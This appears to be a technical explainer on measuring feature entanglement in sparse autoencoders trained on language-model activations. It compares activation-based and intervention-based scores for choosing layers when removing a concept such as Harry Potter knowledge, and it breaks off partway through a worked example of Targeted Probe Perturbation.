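# Measuring feature entanglement in sparse autoencoders to choose layers for concept intervention

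## What does it mean for a concept to be entangled?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger model, such as a language model. It rewrites those activations as a short list of active units. Some units match concepts, which are properties that people can name and label in data, such as a city, a programming error or a language. To make a model produce more or less of a concept, researchers can look for the units that go with it and change them while the model runs. Entanglement is the degree to which the units that carry or control one concept also carry or control others.

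Suppose a developer has to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from a language model without harming its ability to handle other fiction. The developer collects a target set of passages about Hogwarts, quidditch and Dumbledore, and a retain set of Tolkien, Narnia and ordinary school stories, on which the model should behave as before. Any change outside the target concept is collateral change. Some collateral change is likely because the books share wizards, wands, boarding schools and the name Harry with much other writing.

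### Layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that each part takes a linear projection of the vector as input and adds its output back to the vector instead of replacing it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

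The residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate it, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. So there is no particular reason for a single coordinate to represent a single concept. The stream also has few dimensions for the amount of information it carries. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that the neurons in the first half of a 50-layer transformer outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1.

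Under the superposition hypothesis, as described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a network represents more features than it has dimensions, with each feature stored as a direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of the feature directions must overlap. The overlap causes interference, since activity along one direction also produces slight activity along the directions it overlaps. A toy network compresses many features into few dimensions with a matrix $W$ and reads them back with the transpose, and the off-diagonal entries of $W^TW$ give the interference between each pair. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how such a network packs features into nearly perpendicular arrangements as the features become sparser. The network can tolerate the interference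 because rare features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can suppress the small amount that remains. The 2022 paper left open how far the toy results apply to real networks. If they do apply, a push along a Hogwarts direction also moves other concepts slightly, even without an SAE.

### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to recover the overlapping directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. For an activation vector $x$ their encoder computes, for each unit $i$,

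$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is a learned encoder direction, $b_i$ a learned offset, and ReLU the activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each unit $i$ is a latent, which many papers call a feature. Its activation $f_i(x)$ is zero on most tokens. When the latent is active, it adds its decoder direction $d_i$, a fixed vector, to the reconstruction. The encoder direction, which determines when the latent is active, can differ from $d_i$.

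Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction.

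SAEs come in many variants. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, compares seven designs, several of which differ mainly in the activation function. For example, a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero. The encoder, latents and decoder directions play the same role in all of them.

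Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The difference between an activation and its reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error, which matters when intervening on the activations.

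### Ablating, clamping and adding a direction

An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations that alters what the model does. Ablating a latent means setting its activation to zero, and clamping it means setting its activation to a chosen value $c$, whatever the input. The developer can also add a fixed multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream without setting the latent's activation. Steering means moving activations along a direction to strengthen or weaken a concept, and it includes both clamping and adding.

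For clamping, Templeton and colleagues split the activation into $\hat{x}$ and $e$, changed one latent inside $\hat{x}$, put $e$ back unaltered, and ran the remaining layers on the result. Written out, the new activation is

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

Ablation is the case $c = 0$, which gives $x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$. Adding a direction with strength $\alpha$ gives $x' = x + \alpha d_i$. These interventions all move the activation along the same line, but they differ in how far and on which tokens. Ablating a Hogwarts latent does nothing on a page of Tolkien where the latent is inactive, but clamping it to a negative value at every token, or subtracting its direction everywhere, changes the activations on that page too.

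Adding the error back lets the developer separate the effect of the intervention from the effect of a poor reconstruction. If the later layers received only $\hat{x}$, the model's output would change even when nobody had touched a latent. The experiments in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) included the error term for this reason. But any information about Harry Potter in the error remains even if the developer ablates every latent.

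The effect of an intervention also depends on its strength. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They typically had to go outside the observed range to get an interesting effect, and suspected this was because they changed one latent at a time, while several related latents fire together in ordinary text. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one repeated token. Changing a few latents strongly can therefore alter behaviour even when many others carry the same concept. But ablation removes a concept's influence completely only if the experimenter has found all the latents that represent it, as Karvonen and colleagues note.

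### Three facts under one name

The word entanglement covers three separate facts about latents and concepts.

One latent may respond to several concepts. If a latent fires on both Hogwarts and Narnia, ablating it affects both, so the developer cannot use that latent to remove one and keep the other.

One concept may be spread across several latents. A fantasy franchise, for example, might have one latent for the characters' names, another for the school and a third for the spells. Ablating only the school latent would leave most of the concept in place. To remove the rest, the developer has to change more latents, and each additional one increases the risk of unintentionally changing other concepts.

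Changing one latent may alter several concepts in the output. For example, a latent might fire only on text about Harry Potter, yet suppressing it could also make the model worse at stories about boarding schools, because later layers use the same direction for both. Detecting this requires intervening on the latent, since a list of the texts on which it fires doesn't show the effect.

Some of these facts can be true while others are false. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. Most latents were informative about only one of the four concepts, but each concept was distributed over many latents. A simple classifier generally needed about ten of them before its performance levelled off. Steering the single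 best latent for a concept often changed other concepts as well. These side effects are more significant because they appeared even in an easy setting, with artificial sentences and only four concepts. A latent that responds to only one of those four may well respond to another concept that wasn't labelled.

Separability is how well activations distinguish one concept from others, and one can measure it without intervening on the model. Selectivity is how much an intervention changes its target concept relative to other concepts.

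### Splitting, absorption and the training loss

Feature splitting means that one concept is spread over several latents. It often appears when researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. The pieces can be easy to recognise, as when Chanin and colleagues found one latent that fired on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another that fired on tokens beginning with a capital "L". This kind of splitting is mostly a nuisance for the developer, who has to find all the pieces.

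Feature absorption, which is less predictable, occurs when a general latent fails to fire because a more specific latent fires in its place. Chanin and colleagues, who coined the term, examined a latent at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It fired on most such tokens but not on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction contained a small "starts with S" component. This component was about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer about the word's first letter, and the effect disappeared once the researchers removed the S component from that latent.

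The cause is a hierarchy in which every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. If the two properties have perpendicular directions of length 1, two separate latents, each with activation 1, incur a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$ on the token "short". A single latent whose decoder direction is the sum of the two reconstructs the token equally well with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy SAE with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one fired only alongside another.

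A passage about Hogwarts is nearly always about magic, so an SAE could fold the general magic direction into its Hogwarts latent. That latent would activate only on text about the franchise, but clamping it to a negative value at every token would push all fantasy writing away from magic. Ablating the general magic latent would leave the Hogwarts passages unchanged.

Nothing in the training loss directly penalizes entanglement. The loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, which is a proxy for interpretability and can cause absorption. Neither term involves concepts or labels, and neither depends on the model's output, so how later layers use a decoder direction doesn't affect the loss. As an extreme case, Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly yet offer no insight. Each latent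 would represent a complete activation, combining, for example, Harry Potter, the English language and the grammar of the sentence. When SAEs do separate concepts, the separation is a by-product of sparsity.

### Why the developer has to choose a layer

Researchers usually train an SAE on the activations of one layer. Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, has SAEs for all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE has its own latents, so latent 6510 at layer 3 has no special connection with latent 6510 at layer 4. A developer looking for the Harry Potter concept in this model therefore has 26 sets of latents to search. The concept may be captured by a single latent at one layer, split across several at another, and partly absorbed into other latents at a third.

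The model's own representation also changes with depth. In the earliest layers, the residual stream at the token "Harry" holds little more than the token itself, so the prince and the wizard have similar representations until attention adds context. In later layers, information may move to other tokens. Chanin and colleagues found that ablations on a word had little effect on the first-letter task past layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention had already moved the letter information to the final token of the prompt. Templeton and colleagues also suspect that many features are spread across several layers. An SAE on the residual stream can capture only what earlier layers have added to such a feature.

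Many researchers have chosen a middle layer. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of the smaller Pythia-160M. Templeton and colleagues also chose the middle layer, reasoning that it was likely to contain interesting, abstract features. That is a sensible guess about where concepts are, but it doesn't measure how well they separate there. Chanin and colleagues did compare absorption rates across layers, up to layer 17, and saw no obvious pattern.

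## How is entanglement measured from activations?

The method of scoring layers for comparison that takes the least work is to run the target set and the retain set through the model, record how strongly every latent fires on every passage, and compare the two records. This requires labeled passages but no intervention, so one pass over the data can score all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. Some measures use only the list of latents that fire, others use average strength, and others use the whole range of activations. The choice matters because two measures can rank the same two layers in opposite orders.

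### Set overlap and shared mass

The simplest measure compares lists. If $A$ is the set of latents active on the target set and $B$ the set active on the retain set, their Jaccard overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A value of 0 means the two sets share no active latents, and 1 means they activate exactly the same ones. The developer has to decide what counts as active, for example by setting a cut-off on the mean activation or by taking a fixed number of the strongest latents. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, took the 80 strongest for each concept, then divided the number that appeared on every concept's list by the number that appeared on at least one. For four parts of speech, the overlap was around 38% among the coordinates of Gemma-2-2B's own activations, around 18% in an SAE with 16,000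 latents, and lower still in an SAE with 65,000.

With more than two concepts, this version of the measure undercounts shared latents, because a latent counts as shared only if it is on every concept's list. In DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries with 14 categories, a latent on the lists for 13 of them counts as unshared. A developer who wants to remove one concept would do better to compare it with each retained concept separately.

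Jaccard overlap also ignores strength, which one can include by comparing mean activations. Let $t_i$ be the mean activation of latent $i$ on the target set and $r_i$ its mean on the retain set. The shared activation mass is

$$\frac{\sum_i \min(t_i, r_i)}{\sum_i t_i}$$

The entanglement score is 0 when no latent fires on both sets, and 1 when every latent fires at least as strongly on the retain set as on the target set. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't change if all the activations at one layer are larger than at another.

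Suppose the SAEs at two layers, P and Q, have four latents each, with these mean activations:

| | Layer P | Layer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Target set | (4, 4, 0, 0) | (8, 1, 1, 0) |
| Retain set | (0, 4, 4, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 5) |
| Jaccard overlap | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Shared mass | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ablating latent 1 removes | 50% of target, 0% of retain | 80% of target, 12.5% of retain |
| Ablating all latents active on the target removes | 100% of target, 50% of retain | 100% of target, 37.5% of retain |

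At P, the target activates latents 1 and 2 and the retain set activates latents 2 and 3, so they share one latent out of three. At Q, the target activates latents 1 to 3 and the retain set activates all four, so they share three out of four. P therefore looks less entangled by Jaccard overlap. Shared mass reverses the ranking, because the minima of the target and retain activations add up to 4 out of a target total of 8 at P, but only 3 out of 10 at Q.

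The better layer depends on how much change to other fiction the developer can accept, so a single overlap figure isn't enough to choose by. P suits a developer who can accept none, because ablating latent 1 there removes half of the target activation and none of the retain activation. Removing the other half at P means ablating latent 2 as well, which also removes half of the retain activation. A developer who needs most of the concept gone would do better with Q, where one latent carries 80% of it.

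The Jaccard ranking is also sensitive to the activation threshold. If a latent needed a mean activation of at least 2 to count as active, only latent 1 would be active at Q for the target, and only latent 4 for the retain set. The overlap at Q would fall from 3/4 to 0 while P stayed at 1/3, so Q would then look less entangled than P by both measures.

Shared mass needs no cut-off, but it counts a unit of activation equally in every latent, even though a latent with a longer decoder direction moves the residual stream further for the same activation. Multiplying each activation by $\|d_i\|$ corrects for this. Even with this correction, the percentages in the table are only shares of activation, and the effect on the model's output also depends on the later layers.

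Set overlap can also be measured on inputs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of examples it applies to, and a latent as the set of examples on which it fires. The error in matching one to the other is the share of examples that belong to only one of the two sets. The results depend on whether the search starts from the concept or from the latent. In the paper's illustration, a search for latents that cover all the tiger images finds three, one of which also fires on cars. A developer who starts from the concept and lists its latents could miss the cars, unless the retain set happens to contain some.

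### The contrast score of SAUCE

Before ablating anything, the developer has to choose particular latents. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *SAUCE*, describe a method for removing concepts from models that take images and text, such as LLaVA-v1.5-7B. They score each latent by comparing images that contain the concept with images that don't. If $\mu_i^+$ is the mean activation of latent $i$ on the images with the concept and $\mu_i^-$ its mean on those without it, the score is

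$$S_i = \frac{\mu_i^+}{\sum_j \mu_j^+ + \delta} - \frac{\mu_i^-}{\sum_j \mu_j^- + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each fraction is the latent's share of the total activation. A score near 1 means that the latent accounts for nearly all the activation on the target and almost none elsewhere. A score of 0 means that its share is the same on both sides, and a negative score means that it is more typical of the other images. Li and colleagues pick the latents with the highest scores and multiply their activations by $-0.5$ while the model runs, which goes further than ablation.

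In the worked example, the scores are $(0.5, 0, -0.5, 0)$ at P and $(0.675, -0.025, -0.025, -0.625)$ at Q. The method picks latent 1 at both layers, with a higher score at Q. If one first scales each set of mean activations to add up to 1, the shared mass equals 1 minus the sum of the positive scores, which gives 0.5 at P and 0.325 at Q.

The contrast score uses one average for everything that isn't the target, which can hide a serious overlap with a single concept. For example, the 20 objects that Li and colleagues tried to remove include cats and tigers. Suppose cats are the target and the comparison set has equal numbers of images of the other 19 objects. If a latent fires equally on cats and tigers and on nothing else, its mean on the comparison set is only 1/19 of its mean on cats. It would score close to a latent that fires only on cats, though suppressing it would affect tigers as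 much as cats. Computing the score against each retained concept separately and keeping the lowest value would reveal the overlap.

Li and colleagues report that SAUCE outperformed the best earlier methods by an average of 18.04% in unlearning quality. That result is for the whole procedure, including the negative multiplier, and doesn't show how much the score contributed. They trained each SAE on the second-to-last layer of the image encoder, so they didn't use the score to compare layers.

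### The Jensen–Shannon separability score

A mean of 4 can come from a latent that fires at strength 4 on every passage, or from one that fires at strength 40 on a tenth of them. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions. For each latent $j$ and each of $k$ concepts, they estimate $f_{j,i}$, the distribution of the latent's activations on examples of concept $i$. They average these into a mixture

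$$M_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_{j,i}$$

and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$\mathrm{JSD}_j = H(M_j) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_{j,i})$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the concepts produce the same activations, mixing them adds no uncertainty and the divergence is 0. If the distributions don't overlap at all, the divergence reaches its maximum of $\log_2 k$. The score for a latent, and the score for a layer with $m$ latents, are

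$$D_j = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JSD}_j}{\log_2 k}}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D_j$$

Both lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean better separation. When all the concepts are equally common, the divergence equals the information that the latent's activation gives about which concept is present. The score is the square root of the divergence, so a latent with a score of 0.65 provides about 42% of the information needed to identify the concept.

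A latent can have a high score and still be unsafe to ablate. Suppose a latent always fires at strength 2 on Narnia passages and at strength 6 on Hogwarts passages. The two distributions don't overlap, so its score is 1, but ablating it would affect both kinds of passage. Only an intervention that depends on activation strength could affect them differently.

Under a special rule that matters for SAEs, Fereidouni and colleagues also assign a score of 1 to any latent whose activations all belong to one concept. A latent that fires at strength 4 on half of the Hogwarts passages and never on other fiction would score 0.56 under the formula if the passages where it doesn't fire count as zeros, but the rule gives it 1. A latent that fires on only one passage in the dataset would also get 1. Wide and sparse SAEs tend to have more latents that rarely fire, so the rule could raise their average scores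 even if concepts are no easier to isolate.

The layer score also gives equal weight to every latent. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object to this kind of average because a few latents account for much of the activation. Across the SAEs they studied, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often carried a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, and over 30% in some SAEs. In an SAE with 16,000 latents, those ten get only about 0.06% of the weight in an unweighted average. Zhang and Wang also found that the dominant latents were less interpretable, so an unweighted score may overstate quality most for those latents.

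Finally, the score measures latents one at a time, but a combination of latents can be more specific than any one of them. If one latent fires on Hogwarts and Narnia, and another on Hogwarts and boarding schools, the two fire together only on Hogwarts. Zhang and colleagues prove that a combination of latents in an SAE with the ReLU activation function can single out a concept if and only if no other examples lie inside, or arbitrarily close to, the smallest convex region containing the concept's examples. A developer could target Hogwarts by intervening only when both latents are active, but both would still count as mixed in the layer score.

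### Fereidouni's experiment

Fereidouni and colleagues tested the score on Gemma-2-2B and on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, using publicly available SAEs. They used five datasets: words labelled by part of speech, named entities of seven types, news stories on four topics, texts expressing six emotions, and the DBpedia entries. All the interventions took place at the last layer, just before the model produces its output. The separability scores were as follows, with the average number of active latents in brackets:

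| Representation | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no SAE | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| Gemma SAE, 16,000 latents (116) | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| Gemma SAE, 16,000 latents (285) | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| Gemma SAE, 65,000 latents (93) | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| Gemma SAE, 65,000 latents (197) | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
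| DeepSeek, no SAE | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek SAE | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

Every SAE scored higher than the model's own activations. At each width, the sparser SAE scored higher on all five datasets.

In the first version of the paper, which Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, more sparsity didn't always improve separability. That version included more extreme levels of sparsity and two datasets of positive and negative film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, that the published version leaves out. Separability fell by 18.06% on SST-2 when the average number of active latents went from 116 to 55, and by 11.50% on IMDB when it went from 48 to 15. News stories showed a smaller decline. The two versions are compatible, because the published comparisons stop at 93 active latents and the large declines occurred below 116. But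 the evidence for a reversal comes mainly from two datasets with only two concepts each, so the point at which sparsity starts to reduce separability may be different elsewhere.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) also gives a reason not to use sparsity as a stand-in for separation. It tests whether SAEs assign different latents to different meanings of the same word. SAEs with a plain ReLU did best, ahead of JumpReLU and TopK, even though researchers developed those two to better balance sparsity and reconstruction error.

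The second half of Fereidouni's experiment tested whether separability makes it easier to remove a concept. The model had to name the category of each example, and the researchers tried to make it fail on one category while still recognising the others. They measured selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the target category minus the average drop on the others. They also computed a similar figure for the model's confidence and recorded the increase in perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

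The comparison covers three kinds of intervention. Full masking sets the most active latents for the concept to zero, whatever their current value. Partial suppression reduces a latent's activation only to the extent that the activation is typical of the target. Range masking, one such method, suppresses activations within 2.5 standard deviations of the latent's mean on the target. Adaptive dampening weakens activations more the closer they are to that mean. AURA, an earlier method, multiplies each latent by a fixed factor based on how well the latent identifies the concept.

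The third kind, which Fereidouni and colleagues introduced, is a finer form of partial suppression called Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP). For an activation of strength $x$ in latent $j$, it computes the probability that the input contains the target concept $c$, assuming that all the concepts are equally common:

$$\pi_{j,c}(x) = \frac{f_{j,c}(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_{j,i}(x)}$$

APP then multiplies the activation by $1 - \pi_{j,c}(x)$. If the value is as likely under the target as under one other concept, and impossible under the rest, APP halves the activation. For the latent that fires at strength 2 on Narnia and 6 on Hogwarts, APP would remove the 6 and keep the 2. It does not change activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target mean, where the estimates are unreliable, so an unusually strong Hogwarts activation could remain unchanged.

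Full masking did poorly. On parts of speech, using the SAE with 65,000 latents and 93 active, it reduced accuracy by 0.676 on both the target and the other categories. APP reduced accuracy by 0.581 on the target and 0.278 on the others. On news stories, the two methods were about equally selective when measured by accuracy, at 0.602 and 0.601. But full masking reduced the model's confidence by 0.434 on the target topic and 0.428 on the others, whereas APP slightly raised confidence on the other topics. Full masking raised perplexity by 4.76, and APP raised it by 0.23.

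Across the four Gemma SAEs, full masking was the worst method in 36 of 40 comparisons. APP caused the smallest increase in perplexity in all 25 Gemma settings, but it wasn't always the most selective, and AURA came first by accuracy in 14 of them. SAEs helped mainly with partial interventions. Intervening on the SAE rather than on the model's own activations made APP more selective in 38 of 40 comparisons and AURA in all 40, but full masking in only 19.

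The DeepSeek results are less favourable to SAEs. APP was again more selective with the SAE on most datasets, but it raised perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1, compared with less than 0.3 on the model's own activations. Some of this increase may come from imperfect reconstruction rather than from removing the concept. Most of the figures come from a single run, although the researchers repeated the runs on some datasets and got the same ranking of methods.

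Fereidouni and colleagues then compared separability with selectivity across both models, with and without SAEs. The correlation was 0.771 for the average of the partial methods and 0.657 for full masking. These correlations mix differences between SAEs and ordinary activations with differences among SAEs. Ordinary activations have low separability and low selectivity, which would produce a positive correlation even if the separability score couldn't rank SAEs.

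In the separate results for Gemma, separability didn't always predict which SAE would give the most selective interventions. With APP, the SAE with the lowest separability was the most selective for both parts of speech and news stories. On DBpedia, however, the four SAEs ranked in the same order on separability and selectivity. A developer choosing a layer would also be comparing only SAEs, so the overall correlation probably overstates how much the score would help. The experiment also provides little evidence about depth, since neither version includes early or middle layers. The first version did repeat the separability analysis one layer earlier, at layer 24, and found similar patterns.

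### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

A layer can have well-separated latents and still spread the target concept over many of them. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for this problem, the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), alongside an SAE trained with concept labels. A monosemantic latent represents a single concept. The first step in computing the FMS is to train a decision tree on examples labelled as containing the concept or not. The tree classifies each example by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the latents' activations.

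The latent in the tree's first question is the most informative one. Its accuracy on its own, $a_0$, is the feature capacity. The researchers then remove the $p$ best latents and measure the accuracy $a_p$ of the best one that remains. This gives the local score:

$$\mathrm{FMS}_{local}@p = 2(a_0 - a_p)$$

With $p = 1$, the local score is 1 if the best latent identifies the concept perfectly and the next best does no better than a coin toss. It is 0 if the next best is just as good. For the global score, they let the tree use more latents, with accuracy $a^{cum}_i$ at each step, until it is almost perfect after $n$ steps:

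$$\mathrm{FMS}_{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a^{cum}_i - a_0)$$

A high global score means that additional latents add little. The score for one concept is the capacity multiplied by the average of the other two parts:

$$\mathrm{FMS}@p = a_0 \times \frac{\mathrm{FMS}_{local}@p + \mathrm{FMS}_{global}}{2}$$

Härle and colleagues take the mean across concepts when there are several. In their example, a publicly available SAE for Llama 3, the best latent had an accuracy of 0.75. Removing it lowered the accuracy by only 0.05, which gives a local score of 0.10. The global score was 0.79. They report an overall score of 0.34, compared with 1 for a perfectly isolated concept.

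Low scores are harder to interpret. If an SAE carries no information about a concept, the best latent has an accuracy of 0.5 and adding others doesn't help. The local score is then 0 and the global score 1, which gives a total score of 0.25. If two latents split the concept evenly and neither fires on anything else, each has an accuracy of 0.75 on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and the two together are perfect. The total score is then about 0.28, even though a developer could remove the concept cleanly by ablating both. It is therefore better to look at the three parts separately than to rank layers by the total score.

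FMS also depends on the negative examples. A latent that fires on both Hogwarts and Narnia can have perfect accuracy if the negative examples are all news stories. The score would then be high even though ablating the latent would damage a concept the developer wants to keep. Using the retain set as the negative examples reduces this risk, but only for concepts in that set.

### Disentanglement and completeness

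The DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) scores, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018 for learned representations in general, measure sharing and spreading separately. To compute them, one trains a classifier for each concept and records how much it relies on each latent in a table of importances $R_{ij}$, for latent $i$ and concept $j$.

Disentanglement measures whether each latent matters for only one concept. For latent $i$, one divides its importances by their total to get proportions $p_{ij}$ and computes

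$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_{ij} \log_k p_{ij}$$

The sum is the negative of the entropy, so $D_i$ is 1 if the latent matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all $k$. The overall score averages $D_i$ across latents, giving more weight to those with greater total importance. This partly addresses Zhang and Wang's objection to unweighted averages, although it weights latents by their use in a classifier rather than by their activation.

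Completeness measures whether each concept depends on only one latent. For concept $j$, one divides the importances by the total for that concept to get proportions $q_{ij}$ over the $m$ latents:

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_{ij} \log_m q_{ij}$$

A value of 1 means that a single latent carries the concept, and 0 means that all the latents contribute equally. Informativeness is the classifier's accuracy. The other two scores mean little if the classifier can't recognise the concept.

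Treating the mean activations from the worked example as importances shows how the scores behave. Disentanglement is almost the same at P (0.50) and Q (0.53). Completeness for the target is 0.50 at P and 0.54 at Q, but completeness for the retain set is 0.50 at P and only 0.23 at Q. Averaging the two completeness scores therefore favours P, by 0.50 to 0.38, even though the target is more concentrated at Q. A developer who wants to remove one concept should look only at completeness for the target, because how compactly the SAE stores the other concepts is irrelevant to that goal.

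Completeness can also look high in an SAE because the logarithm uses the number of latents as its base. If a concept depends equally on ten latents out of 16,384, its completeness is 0.76. With a hundred latents, it is still 0.53. The same ten latents give a higher score in a wider SAE, so scores are comparable only between layers whose SAEs have the same width.

The scores also depend on the type of classifier. If two latents carry the same information, a classifier that favours simple solutions may use only one of them. Completeness would then be high, even though ablating that latent would leave the concept available in the other. FMS detects such duplicates because it removes the best latent and tests the rest.

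### The Tversky score, which needs no labels

Unlike the other measures, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score doesn't require anyone to name concepts or label examples. Filus and Pokuciński proposed it in July 2026 in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. The method describes each image by the set of latents active on it, meaning those above their mean activation in the training data. To score a latent, it takes pairs of images on which that latent is active and compares their sets. At the default setting, the score is the average Jaccard overlap across the pairs. A high score means that the images on which the latent is active also have many other active latents in common. For instance, a latent for bird wings should often be active alongside latents for beaks and feathers.

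Filus and Pokuciński designed the score as an alternative to the one in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). Neither score needs labels, but the earlier one uses a separate image model to judge whether the images that activate a latent are similar, so its results depend on that model. Some image models place all their representations close together, which makes even unrelated images look similar and the scores too high.

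They tested both scores on SAEs for three image models by removing the latents most important for a class of image and measuring how much a classifier's accuracy on that class fell. When they removed one latent, the correlation between the Tversky score and the fall in accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.84. For one of the models, CLIP, the correlation dropped to 0.16 when they removed 32 latents. The test measured only damage to the target class, so it shows that the latents with the largest weights were important for that class, but it doesn't show whether removing them harmed other classes.

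The score can also be low for a latent that represents one clear concept. A latent for the colour red might fire on cars, flowers and flags, which activate few other latents in common. And because the measure uses no labels, it gives no information about a specific concept such as Harry Potter. It can help identify SAEs with many incoherent latents, but comparing layers for a specific concept still requires a target set and a retain set.

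## How is entanglement measured by intervening?

Intervention tests change a latent and measure the effect on the target concept and on everything else. Activation measures don't capture these effects. The quickest tests use a simple classifier to detect each concept in the altered activations. Slower tests run the rest of the model and check its answers.

### Targeted Probe Perturbation

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP). TPP requires a dataset where each text belongs to exactly one class, such as biographies sorted by profession.

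The researchers first train a linear probe for each class. This is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and decides whether the text belongs to the class. They then give every latent $i$ an attribution score for every class $c$:

$$I(i,c) = (d_i \cdot P_c)(\mu_{i,c}^{+} - \mu_{i,c}^{-})$$

Here $P_c$ is the probe's weight vector, and $\mu_{i,c}^{+}$ and $\mu_{i,c}^{-}$ are the latent's mean activations on texts inside and outside the class. The first factor is the effect of one unit of activation on the probe's output. The second is how much more active the latent is on the class than elsewhere, so a latent with equal means scores 0 even if its direction matches the probe's.

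Next, they set the highest-scoring latents for one class to zero and record how much accuracy each probe loses, including the probes for the other classes. They repeat this for every class. If $A_j$ is the original accuracy of probe $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after ablating the latents for class $i$, the score for $m$ classes is

$$S_{TPP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

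The score is the average drop for the targeted probes minus the average drop for the others, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) defines it. The formula printed in SAEBench subtracts in the opposite order, which would give a good SAE a negative score.

Suppose the classes are three fantasy series, and the probes lose the following amounts of accuracy:

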